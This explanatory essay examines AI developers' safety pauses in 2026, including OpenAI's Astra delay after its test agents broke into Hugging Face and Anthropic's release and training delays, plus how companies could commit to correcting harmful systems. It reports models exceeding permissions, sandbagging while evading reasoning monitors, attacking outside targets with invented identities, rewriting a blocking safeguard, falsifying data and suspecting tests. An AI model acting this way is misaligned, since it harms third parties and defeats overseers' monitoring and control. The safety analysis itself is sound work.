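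### When does a lone pause reduce risk?

A calculation with invented numbers shows what the argument against one developer pausing alone depends on. Suppose a careful developer has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe over some period, its rival has a 4% chance, and the two risks are independent. The chance that neither causes a catastrophe is 0.98 × 0.96, or 94.08%, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is 5.92%.

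If the careful developer pauses and its risk falls to zero, only the rival's 4% risk remains, and the world is safer. But customers, investors and researchers might move to the rival, which might then build more powerful models or spend less time testing them. If that pushed the rival's risk above 5.92%, the total risk before anyone paused, the pause would have made the world less safe.

The rival's risk can therefore rise by 1.92 percentage points before the pause does harm. This margin depends mostly on how dangerous the careful developer's own model is. It would be only 0.48 points if that model carried a risk of 0.5%, and 9.6 points if the risk were 10%. Companies write pause clauses for models that their own tests suggest are dangerous, so the case for a lone pause is strongest when such a clause would apply. To justify releasing a model they believed carried a 10% risk because of the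 competition, an executive would have to believe that pausing would raise the rival's risk from 4% to more than 13.6%.

### What the calculation leaves out

A pause is temporary, so the careful developer's risk doesn't stay at zero. The long-run risk depends on whether that developer returns with a safer model and on what its rival has done in the meantime.

| Invented scenario | Careful developer's risk | Rival's risk | Total risk |
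|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody pauses | 2% | 4% | 5.92% |
| The careful developer stops for good, and the rival carries on as before | 0% | 4% | 4% |
| The careful developer stops for good, and the rival speeds up | 0% | 7% | 7% |
| The careful developer returns with half the risk, and the rival is unchanged | 1% | 4% | 4.96% |
| The careful developer returns with half the risk, and the rival copies some of its precautions | 1% | 3% | 3.97% |
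| Both developers halve their risk | 1% | 2% | 2.98% |

A visible pause might embarrass a rival into testing more thoroughly, or give regulators a reason to ask why it hadn't paused too. It might also give the rival a few months to win the pausing developer's customers. The length of the pause probably matters a lot, since a business that has built its products around one model is unlikely to switch because the next version is three weeks late.

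Safeguards can put a company at a competitive disadvantage even without a pause. Constantin reports that the monitoring OpenAI introduced in August adds about 20% to its computing costs. A competitor without such monitoring could spend that money on training. The competitive argument therefore applies to almost any expensive precaution, and a company that accepted it whenever convenient would soon have few precautions left.

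The two risks may not be independent either. If both companies trained their models with the same flawed method, the models might cause a catastrophe in the same circumstances. With complete overlap, the total risk would be 4% even before the careful developer paused. The pause would remove no risk unless it led someone to find the flaw, and any increase in the rival's risk would raise the total.

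The effect of a pause on a company's credibility is harder to quantify. If a company pauses even when doing so hurts its business, its other promises may be more believable, including to rivals considering a joint slowdown. Those rivals have reason to doubt it if it drops the commitment once competition becomes uncomfortable. However, a developer that fell far behind might also lose influence over policy, because governments tend to listen to whoever has the most advanced models. Anthropic's concern about losing its ability to do safety research is reasonable for a long pause but much less convincing for a short one.

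The example's most serious omission is that nobody can measure these risks. The decision changes at 5.92%, but no company could tell a rival whose risk would rise to 5.8% from one whose risk would rise to 6%. The company making the estimate also earns more if it concludes that its rival is reckless. It may reach that conclusion sincerely, since its staff know their own precautions in detail but see only what other companies make public. Two developers could each believe that they carried a 2% risk and the other 4%, though at least one would be wrong. Each would decide that pausing would help a less careful rival, so neither would stop.

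### Slowing down together

The last row of the table shows why developers turned to coordination. If both companies take more care, the total risk halves, and neither has to worry that its caution will benefit the other.

In February, Anthropic recommended that third parties decide which developers must make a safety case and whether the case is good enough. It wanted governments to harmonise their standards and suggested that auditors or standards bodies could do some of this work until then. In June the company called for the option to pause, which the industry can't really have unless each developer can check that the others have stopped. Employees followed in July with a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Their support could matter, since staff had helped to reverse a board decision at OpenAI. Amodei made the case for slower development in a September essay, and other laboratories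 responded to it.

OpenAI also argues that a laboratory holding back alone can lose ground. It had slowed its own work in August, after the Hugging Face break-in and preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have reached a critical level of hacking ability. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, describes a later post in which the company, Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, make this argument and propose limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. The limits would rise as people became more confident in the safeguards. Before passing each one, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate, beginning with how well people can monitor the model.

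OpenAI has not specified where the first limit would fall or how a company would pass the check. It suggests perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts text, as a common measure of progress alongside other tests. Perplexity takes little computation, and companies can compare their results if they all use the same text. But it is only an indirect sign of danger. Two models that predict text equally well could differ greatly in their ability to break into a computer network, especially if one had better tools or more training after the initial stage.

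Shared checks could also restore Anthropic's duty to delay. If every developer of highly capable models had to make a strong safety argument to an outside body, Anthropic would have the evidence about its competitors that its policy requires, and would have to hold back any highly capable model of its own that fell below their standard. But because that duty depends on all of the competitors, one major developer that refused to take part could release Anthropic from it.

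## What happened when OpenAI and Anthropic held models back in 2026?

OpenAI and Anthropic held models back in 2026 without waiting for their rivals to do the same. Between July and September, OpenAI stopped parts of its research and delayed a model called Astra. In November, Anthropic announced that it had delayed the general release of new models, limited its own staff's use of one model, and put off training the next. OpenAI responded first to harm its agents had caused and then to a risk it had predicted, while Anthropic responded only to predicted risk.

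### The break-in at Hugging Face

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's servers in July were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. In each of its 869 challenges, a model must turn a known software flaw into a working attack and retrieve a hidden piece of text as proof. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the model the company released in September, links the incident to the hardest of these challenges.

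OpenAI later concluded from tests that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the break-in. Its researchers had therefore been running models with less protection than those products had.

OpenAI immediately halted research runs that could execute code or reach the internet. It soon restored a more restricted way of running code, then decided case by case what else could resume. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results) on its latest models intended for deployment. OpenAI used the time to look for weaknesses in its research systems and to extend monitoring to more of those systems.

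OpenAI continued smaller training runs and evaluations under stricter controls, partly because it needed them to find out how its models behaved. It moved safety and alignment work to the new, more secure systems first. OpenAI's posts don't mention any interruption for customers, and GPT-5.6 Sol remained the best OpenAI model available to them.

| What OpenAI held back | When it resumed |
|---|---|
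| Research runs that could execute code or reach the internet with tools | Case by case, starting soon after the incident |
| Reinforcement learning on models intended for deployment, including some of Astra's | After two weeks, on a smaller scale |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run, for future versions of Astra | 28 August |
| Internal work with Astra that fell short of new security rules | As each piece of work met the rules; many had not by 18 August |
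| Astra's release | 3 September |
| Some small experimental training runs | Still on hold on 1 September |

### Astra's delay and release

OpenAI announced its concerns about Astra on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It had concluded the night before that it could not "rule out" a Critical rating for cybersecurity, the highest in its Preparedness Framework. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, important systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a general goal. Astra had played no part in the break-in.

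OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that didn't meet its new security rules and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the Preparedness Framework required the company to slow development until it had the right safeguards. This is one of the few public cases of a written pause obligation taking effect. OpenAI acted before establishing that Astra was Critical, treating the uncertainty as a reason for caution.

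By 1 September OpenAI had decided that Astra was Critical. In one evaluation, its experts gave Astra a web browser's source code, standard research tools and up to 64 helper agents, then supervised without offering ideas. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack, but the experts found that this version lacked some of the browser's usual protections. Astra took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It also took control of a well-defended operating system within 12 hours.

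OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the model went first to a limited set of organisations in Daybreak, OpenAI's access programme for security work, and that paying users and developers would get it "in the coming days". Only a small group of testers could use Astra's most advanced hacking abilities.

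The pause may account for only some of those 27 days. Axios reported in August that the timing of Astra's release had been unclear even before the announcement. If OpenAI had always meant to launch in late August, the pause delayed the release by about a week.

OpenAI restarted its largest training run six days before the release. The run was for future versions of Astra, so OpenAI was already training more advanced models when it told the public that Astra was Critical.

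### The evidence for restarting

OpenAI published Astra's test results but no pass marks, so outsiders don't know what score would have kept it on hold. The evidence covered isolation, monitoring, refusals and misconduct.

Isolation was the most direct response to the July incident. Code that a model writes must now run in a stronger sandbox (a sealed-off environment). OpenAI also redesigned its networks so that breaking into a single piece of work isn't enough to reach the internet. These barriers have to hold against a very capable attacker. In an internal test with 22 targets modelled on software OpenAI uses, Astra broke through 10 and Sol one. OpenAI says its security doesn't depend on any one of these components, because other layers surround them. This design is reasonable, but the test shows that OpenAI needs those other layers.

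Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used to run the monitored models, which is much less than 20% of all OpenAI's computing. The monitors rely partly on a model's written reasoning, and Astra is better than Sol at controlling what it writes there. OpenAI tested this by telling both models to do badly on purpose in a test of dangerous knowledge and hide it. A monitor that read only their reasoning caught Sol nearly every time and Astra less than 11% of the time. OpenAI concluded that it would probably be "unable to catch it reliably" if Astra covertly tried to do badly on a test.

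Monitors that also saw Astra's actions did much better in some other tests. They caught every successful attack when OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a decoy system. Deliberate underperformance is harder to detect because it looks like an honest mistake. A model that hid its abilities this way could avoid the rating that would trigger a future pause.

OpenAI wrote in the system card that it would not accept further losses in monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways to demonstrate alignment. It released Astra's November successor, which was even better at evading such monitors in some tests. Because OpenAI didn't state the limit, outsiders can't tell whether the company kept to it or how close it came.

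In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get past its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed requests for help with hacking, compared with 59% for Sol. Astra still failed to refuse about one request in 12, although further filters stand between the model and the user. The comparison may also overstate the improvement. OpenAI's system card describes a fixed set of test prompts that attacker models wrote to defeat earlier GPT models. If both percentages come from that set, Sol faced attacks designed for models like it.

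After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built its misconduct test from some of the hardest ExploitGym problems. It planted a second flag as a decoy in the surrounding infrastructure, which the model had no permission to attack. A model that stayed within its permissions would usually fail, but the decoy was easier to attack. Sol made a serious attempt on the decoy in about 56% of runs, and Astra never did. Astra solved the assigned problem legitimately in 1.3% of runs, so it nearly always failed rather than go after the decoy.

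That is encouraging, because the test recreated the kind of temptation that had led to the break-in. OpenAI says it did not train Astra on copies of the test, though it penalised cheating in other tasks. But the test used only two kinds of decoy, and Astra's reasoning often raised the possibility that the task was impossible by design. A model may behave better than it otherwise would when its reasoning includes the possibility of a trap. On 9 September, six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that an absence of failures in these tests "does not establish" reliability elsewhere.

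Other tests produced fewer perfect scores. When Astra met an ordinary obstacle during a task, such as a message denying it access to a file, it tried to get around the restriction in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for Sol. OpenAI also replayed 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to earlier models. Its monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses as seriously misaligned, and 73 of Sol's. In one flagged case, a user asked Astra to deploy some code urgently, and Astra rewrote a safeguard that was blocking the deployment.

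### What outside testers found

OpenAI ran most of these tests itself, but it also gave outside organisations access before the release and published summaries of their findings, some of which were less reassuring than its own.

The UK government's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking challenges in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs (12%), Astra went beyond the challenge and attacked outside targets. For example, it wrote malicious code for a public software project and invented identities to win the developers' trust. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out using the internet, this happened in only 2 of 500 runs. The targets were simulated too, so nobody was harmed.

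This situation resembled the July incident at least as closely as OpenAI's decoy test did, and Astra had a perfect record in that test. The difference in results suggests that Astra's good behaviour depends heavily on how clearly someone has told it where the boundaries are. The institute was cautious about its result because Astra often suspected that its surroundings were fake. If Astra attacked only when that suspicion was correct, the result would be weaker evidence of how it would behave in the real world. But models from other companies have wrongly described parts of real systems as simulated before attacking them.

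Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had only three days to test Astra. It found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. At the highest effort setting, Astra mentioned in about half of the runs that it might be in a test. Apollo therefore didn't regard the low rate of misconduct as substantial evidence in either direction.

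Four private companies looked for jailbreaks and found none that met the severity criteria. Irregular, a security firm, tested Astra's hacking ability. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 hardest practical challenges, compared with 34 for Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI could have cited the lack of a successful attack to argue for a rating below Critical, but it chose the stricter rating based on its own experts' tests. This is some evidence that the company was not trying to avoid its obligations.

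OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and the company's leadership determined that Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release. The outside testers did not make that decision.

The UK institute published more evidence on 1 December, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026). Astra and its November successor both took over the institute's hardest simulated company network, without help, in every run they completed. Sol never managed it. The successor's median cost was $168. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, the network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The institute thinks the result supports the Critical rating. The findings therefore strengthen OpenAI's case for pausing, but they don't show whether its safeguards were good enough to justify ending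 the pause after four weeks.

### What Anthropic delayed

Amodei announced Anthropic's delays in his essay of 30 November. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic paused general releases because it had found that its misuse classifiers, the automated filters that detect dangerous requests and answers, were not good enough for more capable models. He said this had delayed some launches.

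Anthropic had also delayed full internal deployment of one advanced model, limiting its use while the company tested it further and strengthened its monitoring. These steps addressed the risk from internal use that Anthropic had emphasised in its August risk report.

In the third delay, Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026). *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that the company mainly wanted time to secure its model weights and improve its alignment work. Amodei said that neither a security incident nor a credible concern about one prompted the decision. Anthropic would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

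The six-week delay applied to pretraining, while the pause on general releases had no announced end date. News coverage tended to conflate the delays. CyberScoop, for example, described a six-week delay to the public release of Anthropic's latest model, but a model that had not begun pretraining in November couldn't have been waiting for release.

In the passages that CyberScoop quotes, Amodei did not name the models involved. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) shows that Anthropic launched two models in the same month as the announcement. Fable 5.2 was already public, so the pause can't have covered everything Anthropic had recently built. Either it began after that launch or it applied only to stronger models. Amodei's remark about the standard that "more capable models" require fits the second explanation better. Customers kept access to the models they already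 had.

Amodei describes Anthropic's trial policy, a 14-day wait before using a new model in research, as a small first step towards a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Two weeks would give staff some time to test a model before it influenced its successors. But Anthropic presumably judges which models advance the frontier, and it can end the wait because it is only a trial.

Anthropic had already delayed a model earlier that year. In April, *Scoop* (Axios, 2026) reported that Anthropic was the first AI company to limit a new model, Mythos Preview, to a hand-picked group because of its hacking abilities. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Amodei said in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back for four months. This was far longer than Astra's delay, although selected partners could use Mythos Preview from April.

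### How the two cases compare

| | OpenAI, July to September | Anthropic, announced in November |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A break-in by its own agents, then a possible Critical rating | Misuse classifiers, security and alignment below the standard it wanted |
| Scope | Some research and training, internal work with Astra, Astra's release | General release of new models, full internal use of one model, pretraining of the next |
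| Length | Two weeks for some training, longer for the largest run, at most 27 days for Astra's release after the warning | At least six weeks for pretraining, no stated end for releases |
| Cost | "Great cost and delays", with no sum published | "Costly delays", with no sum published |
| Disclosure | Several dated posts during the pause, then a detailed system card | One essay, partly after the fact, without naming the models |
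| Resumption test | Published results, which OpenAI's leadership judged sufficient | Anthropic must be satisfied with its own progress |

OpenAI disclosed much more than Anthropic. It announced its doubts about Astra the day after forming them, explained which work had stopped, and published unflattering results along with good ones. Critics can use the 12% figure or the weaker monitoring to argue that OpenAI should have waited. Anthropic has not said how its classifiers performed or how well they need to perform, so critics can't make a comparable argument about them.

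Anthropic did more than its policy required, since Amodei cited neither of the two situations in which it must delay. OpenAI acted under a framework that required it to protect a Critical model during development. Its earlier pause came after its own software committed an embarrassing crime, and it is easier to justify stopping to colleagues after an incident like that than when a filter isn't good enough yet.

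CyberScoop reports that Anthropic has also brought in embedded evaluators from METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. They may be able to check whether Anthropic is limiting a model's internal use, which outsiders could not learn from an essay. Amodei's announcement does not give the evaluators a say in when the delays end.

### Did the pauses cost anything?

On a favourable interpretation, both companies gave up something valuable for safety. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, a six-week delay would use up almost half of it. The company also moved more than 100 staff to safety work, according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI kept its largest training run on hold until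 late August and took on the cost of monitoring.

A sceptic would reply that the pauses were short and that each company decided for itself when it had done enough. The pauses also fitted the companies' commercial plans fairly well.

OpenAI was already preparing a cybersecurity product for a small set of partners in April, according to Axios, so it might have limited access to Astra's hacking abilities anyway. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI considers defensive cybersecurity a critical source of revenue. Restricting the public version makes the special version more valuable. Defenders use sample attacks to check how serious a flaw is, and Astra completed 2.4% of requests to build one under ordinary access and 92% under the access OpenAI gives approved defenders. A Critical rating also shows security companies that the model is very good at the job they want it to do.

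Restricting access also has a real safety reason, since a public model that wrote working attacks for anyone would be dangerous. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI acknowledged the restriction would block some legitimate defensive work. Because the arrangement benefits OpenAI commercially, Astra's staged release is weak evidence of what the company would do if safety and revenue conflicted, though the benefit doesn't show that OpenAI was insincere.

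The timing of Anthropic's announcement also invites suspicion. Amodei published his essay 11 days after the company's shares began trading, when it already had the money from the largest share sale on record (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). If the pretraining delay is exactly six weeks and ends in January, training was due to start on 20 November or later, after the sale. The delay also would not reduce revenue for months, because a model earns nothing until months after its training starts. In the meantime, Anthropic may be able to use some of the idle computing power to serve paying customers.

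Anthropic's shares jumped on the news, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Investors evidently didn't expect the delays to do much damage. Some may have thought that a cautious reputation would attract business customers, or that a company willing to delay its next model must be confident in its current ones. We can't tell from one day's trading which explanation is right, or what Anthropic's motives were. Because the shares rose, Anthropic's directors have yet to face the harder test of deciding whether to continue a pause that lowers the share price.

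The rise also fits Amodei's argument that responsible companies can use "market-like forces" to improve the rest of the industry, because job candidates and customers reward good behaviour and rivals then copy it. If investors also reward a pause, other developers have less reason to fear one. The argument works only if the pause makes models safer, since investors could just as easily reward a token delay.

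Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, which encourages others to race, and that its standard of safety is still "woefully inadequate". He accepts that the company sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage. At other times, he writes, it doesn't, or circumstances force its decision in ways that outsiders can't easily see.

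In January, Anthropic could publish what it improved during its delays, and by how much, before it starts pretraining or lifts its pause on releases. Outsiders could then judge the decision to proceed as they can judge Astra's release. If Anthropic starts on schedule without publishing this, they won't know whether it finished the work or the six weeks just ran out.

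## What does it take to commit to changing a system after demonstrated harm?

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, it was clear whose software had done the damage. Harm to an ordinary user is usually much harder to trace. If a company promises to "evolve the system" when someone demonstrates that the system has caused harm, users still need to know what would count as a demonstration and what the company would change.

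A promise to "evolve" a system after harm commits a developer to very little, because developers replace their models every few months anyway. A developer could keep the promise by releasing its next model on schedule, even if that model had the same fault. A binding promise has to name a remedy: retraining the model, adding a safeguard, restricting who may use it or for what, removing a feature, restoring an earlier version, or withdrawing the system.

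### Five kinds of correction

O'Brien and colleagues call such measures deployment corrections and sort them into five kinds. The last column of this table shows how each kind would apply to an invented companion chatbot that has encouraged some users' delusions.

| Kind of correction | What the developer can do | For the invented chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| User-based restrictions | Block certain users, or admit only approved ones | Close the service to under-18s |
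| Access frequency limits | Cap prompts, users or applications | Limit the number of messages per day |
| Capability or feature restrictions | Filter answers, reset long sessions, limit autonomy, train an ability away | Turn off memory between conversations |
| Use case restrictions | Ban high-stakes uses, narrow the model, limit its tools | Forbid businesses to offer it as a therapist |
| Shutdown | Remove the model from the market, power it off, destroy it, or bar its return until an independent review | Withdraw the chatbot |

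O'Brien and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to restrict a model's capabilities through retraining, steers the model away from dangerous answers without removing its ability to give them. A promise to retrain is therefore worth little unless the company also promises to test the retrained model.

*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends that developers test the procedure for restoring an earlier version in advance. If the new version has changed an agent's stored memory, the company may also have to restore an older copy of that memory. If the agent has acted on outside systems, the company may have to reverse transactions, and some actions, such as sending an email, cannot be undone. The paper advises developers to identify such actions before they switch on a new version.

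### From the first alarm to the repair

The process that O'Brien and colleagues propose, which they adapted from cybersecurity, has four stages:

1. **Preparation.** The developer lists threats, sets triggers, decides who has authority to act, and agrees on fallbacks with customers.
2. **Monitoring and analysis.** Staff watch for those triggers and separate real incidents from false alarms.
3. **Execution.** The developer alerts the authorities, contains the problem and works on its cause.
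4. **Recovery and follow-up.** The developer tests the repair, decides whether to restore service, and works out why its earlier checks failed.

In one imagined case, a week-old model starts giving answers unrelated to users' questions at one in the morning. An automatic rule cuts off all but essential customers because users have marked more than 3% of answers as unsatisfactory. By five o'clock the security team has found that the stray answers all concern biology. The chief executive is asleep, so the team leader follows the response plan and shuts the model down. The team then discovers that the model had hijacked other users' requests to get more computing power for a task. The company waits to bring back an older model until it knows whether that model could do the same.

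Separating containment from repair is useful when drafting a promise. A company can often switch off a feature within a day, but finding and correcting the cause may take weeks. If a promise has only one deadline, the company will probably base it on the slower job, leaving users exposed in the meantime. O'Brien and colleagues also recommend exceptions in contracts that guarantee customers a minimum level of service, since a developer could otherwise feel pressure to restore a dangerous model to meet those guarantees.

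*What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to classify the responses to 1,060 real incidents. It found some communication from those responsible in 51% of cases, any form of remedy in 15%, and the discontinuation of a product or feature in 4%. Companies may have made other changes without announcing them, so these figures could understate how often they fixed something.

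*When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) uses 9,705 incident entries, each represented by one news article, to extend an existing list of ways to reduce AI risk. It adds categories for corrective restrictions, legal action, financial remedies, and avoidance and denial. The data cover what the press reported, and the study did not check whether companies carried out the responses or whether the responses worked. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes current incident response as "fragmented and sometimes improvised" and calls for standard plans.

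An organisation may still have harm to address after it withdraws an AI system, such as the harm to applicants whom a hiring tool wrongly rejected. *AI Debris* (2026) proposes that organisations treat withdrawal as a formal process and make someone responsible for the risks that remain.

### What counts as "demonstrated"?

A promise could define demonstrated harm by a credible report, a statistical signal, an internal finding or a court judgment.

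The quickest evidence of harm is a credible report, such as a detailed account from a family or a hospital, preferably with the conversation attached. It can justify a temporary restriction within days, but the account may be mistaken or the harm may have had another cause.

A statistical signal is a rise in harm above the expected rate, for example after an update. It is better evidence that the product is at fault, but to detect one, the company needs to know the expected rate and may have to wait until many people have been hurt.

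A company investigating its own system has the best evidence, because it has the logs and can test the model. But it is judging itself, and it will find less if it doesn't investigate as thoroughly. *AI Debris* notes that incident reporting works in aviation only because the people who report have some protection from liability. Without similar protection, the paper's proposed process might attract only the organisations "with the least to hide".

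A court judgment is the most demanding standard for demonstrating harm because both sides can test the evidence, but it is nearly useless as a trigger for changing a system. Moen (2026), in *ai chatbot lawsuits*, reports that as of 25 October no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury. Some cases had ended in settlements. A company that had promised to change its chatbot only after losing in court could have avoided the obligation by paying each family to settle.

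A company can require different levels of evidence for different remedies. It could add a filter after one credible report, suspend a feature once its own staff find that it probably contributed to the harm, and require stronger evidence before permanently withdrawing a product that many people use safely.

### Why causation is hard to show

Imagine a man who lives alone starts talking to a chatbot for hours every night. He sleeps less, stops seeing his friends and comes to believe it is conscious. Six weeks later he is in hospital with psychosis. The chatbot may have brought on the illness or made it worse. But *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* points out that people with emerging psychosis may seek out AI companionship, in which case his heavy use would have been an early symptom.

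*Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026) distinguishes between a chatbot that acts as a "catalyst" of new symptoms in a healthy person and one that acts as an "amplifier" of an existing illness. It lists the first published clinical case of new psychosis associated with AI. That patient relapsed after returning to the chatbot, which would normally suggest that the chatbot was the cause. But the patient had also stopped taking antipsychotic medication, which could explain the relapse equally well.

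Collecting more reports of harm doesn't establish that a chatbot caused it. In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analysed 185 accounts submitted to a support group, about half of them from relatives, partners or others close to the user. Clinicians identified delusional beliefs in 102 accounts, and in 50 of those the chatbot had validated the beliefs. Four accounts described a suicide. The researchers couldn't verify the accounts, which came only from people who wanted to report harm, so they treat them as an early warning and not as evidence of causation. The clinicians also agreed only moderately about which accounts described delusions.

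Coincidences are also inevitable at this scale. OpenAI reported possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of its weekly users, or about half a million people, according to Augustin and colleagues. Some of them would have become ill without a chatbot. Morrin and colleagues found that reported harms clustered in the middle of 2025, shortly after an update that OpenAI admitted was excessively sycophantic, meaning too ready to flatter and agree with users. But they note that the cluster may simply reflect growing use.

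A developer could investigate this better than outsiders can. If it released an update to half its users first, it could compare the rates of serious incidents in the two groups. A higher rate in the updated group would be good evidence that the update was harmful, even if nobody could prove what caused one man's illness. That evidence is enough to decide whether to change the product, though not necessarily to decide whom to compensate.

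### How many people are harmed before anyone notices?

Invented numbers can illustrate how long a company might wait for proof of harm. Suppose people have 7.1 million conversations a day with a chatbot, and 1 in 100,000 causes serious harm, or 71 a day. The company audits 20,000 random conversations a day and acts after finding three harmful ones. That would take 15 days on average, assuming it recognizes every harmful conversation it audits.

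The auditors will find an average of 0.2 harmful conversations a day, even if they recognise every one they read. They should therefore expect to find three after 15 days, by which time about 1,070 harmful conversations will have taken place. There is a 42% chance they will have found fewer than three by then, and a 6% chance they still won't have found three after 30 days.

If 1% of harmful conversations also led to a credible report from a user or relative, this would add 0.71 cases a day, more than three times as many as the audits find.

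| How the company finds cases | Cases needed to act | Days until it can expect that many | Harmful conversations by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits only | 3 | 15 | About 1,070 |
| Audits only | 1 | 5 | About 360 |
| Audits, plus reports that arrive a week late | 3 | 8.8 | About 620 |
| Audits, plus immediate reports | 3 | 3.3 | About 230 |
| Audits, plus immediate reports | 1 | 1.1 | About 80 |

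A way for families to report harm may therefore do more good than a much larger audit team. The company would have to audit 91,000 conversations a day to match the effect of immediate reports.

A lower trigger also causes more false alarms. If auditors wrongly judged 1 in 100,000 harmless conversations to be harmful, they would expect to find three cases in 15 days even if the chatbot had harmed nobody. To address this, a company could have a second person check each case. It could also set a low threshold for mild responses, such as filtering, and a high one for a shutdown, as O'Brien and colleagues recommend.

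Real audits would probably do worse than this example. According to *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, some users drift towards delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks, and the risk rarely appears at a single tipping point. An auditor who reads one conversation may see nothing wrong, so sampling whole user histories would be more likely to reveal this kind of harm.

### A promise that outsiders can check

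A promise to change a system needs the same clear trigger and decision-maker as a pause clause. It also needs five things that let outsiders tell whether the company has fixed the problem:

- **A deadline.** The company could promise to contain the problem within a day and to correct its cause within 30.
- **A named remedy.** "We will turn off memory for affected accounts" is checkable, whereas "we will improve our safeguards" is not.
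- **A before-and-after test.** The company runs the same test on the old and new versions, and states in advance what result would count as success.
- **Publication.** The company publishes the change and the test results, including any new problems the change has caused.
- **Follow-up.** The company checks again after a fixed period, because a fix that works in testing may fail in use.

The test is the hardest of these to do well. In the invented example, auditors would have to read 300,000 conversations without finding a harmful one before they could be 95% confident that the rate had fallen below 1 in 100,000. That would take another 15 days. The company could get an earlier indication by replaying the conversations that went wrong and comparing the two versions' answers, but the new version might have learned to handle only those cases.

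Someone outside the company could also confirm the fix. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) proposes a system modelled on how medicines are monitored. Clinicians would identify cases and report them through structured channels, researchers and developers would use the reports to fix models, and regulators would verify that the fixes were made.

### Lessons from recalls and clinical trials

Product recalls already work in a similar way. Bernstein (2026) explains in *From bans to recalls*, a Brookings Institution policy brief, that most US recalls of cars and medical devices are voluntary. Manufacturers cooperate largely because regulators can force them to. Carmakers can also carry out some recalls through software updates, while the regulator still monitors compliance. An AI company could correct a chatbot in the same way.

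Bernstein wants a recall power for companion chatbots, which simulate human relationships. She argues that proposed laws to keep minors away from these products, usually called bans, are really recalls, because a company could bring a chatbot back once it had shown that a redesigned version was safe. No US agency has the power to recall companion chatbots, but the EU's AI Act provides for recalls of high-risk AI systems. A provision quoted in *The Law of Stop* (2026) covers systems that pose a risk even though they comply with the Act. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) adds that the European Commission has discretion over action against the most powerful general-purpose models.

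Bernstein's proposal puts the burden of proof on the company, which is its main strength. But part of her resumption test may be almost impossible to pass, because a company would have to show that its chatbot doesn't disrupt children's social development, which could take years to study. Unless regulators accept evidence that is available sooner, the recall would in practice be a ban.

A clinical trial can be paused before anyone has established that the treatment caused harm. O'Brien and colleagues recount that during the Covid-19 pandemic, AstraZeneca, Johnson & Johnson and Eli Lilly all paused trials after a participant fell ill, although the illness might have been unrelated to the treatment. In such cases the investigator reports the illness to the company, which must report it to the regulator and to an independent safety board. Either the company or the board can pause the trial.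 The board investigates and recommends what to do next, and regulators review the recommendation. AstraZeneca needed approval from regulators in five countries to continue one of its trials.

Many trials also have statistical stopping rules, which researchers write before they see any results. Checking data repeatedly raises the risk of a false alarm, a problem that would also affect a company monitoring its chatbot every day. If researchers accept a 5% risk at each of five checks, the overall risk rises to about 14%. Stopping rules therefore require stronger evidence at each check. One common method for five checks requires a result that chance alone would produce less than 1.6% of the time.

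A trial compares its participants with a control group on a defined list of outcomes. A chatbot company doesn't have that kind of evidence unless it arranges a comparison. Most chatbot users, unlike trial participants, also haven't agreed to take part in an experiment, which is a reason for the company to stop sooner than a trial would.

### Irreversible harm and sudden withdrawal

The most serious objection to waiting for demonstrated harm is that some harm can't be undone. A company can refund a customer who received bad tax advice, but it can't reverse a death. If someone has used a model to design a pathogen and circulated the design, changing the model may prevent another case but won't contain the design already in circulation.

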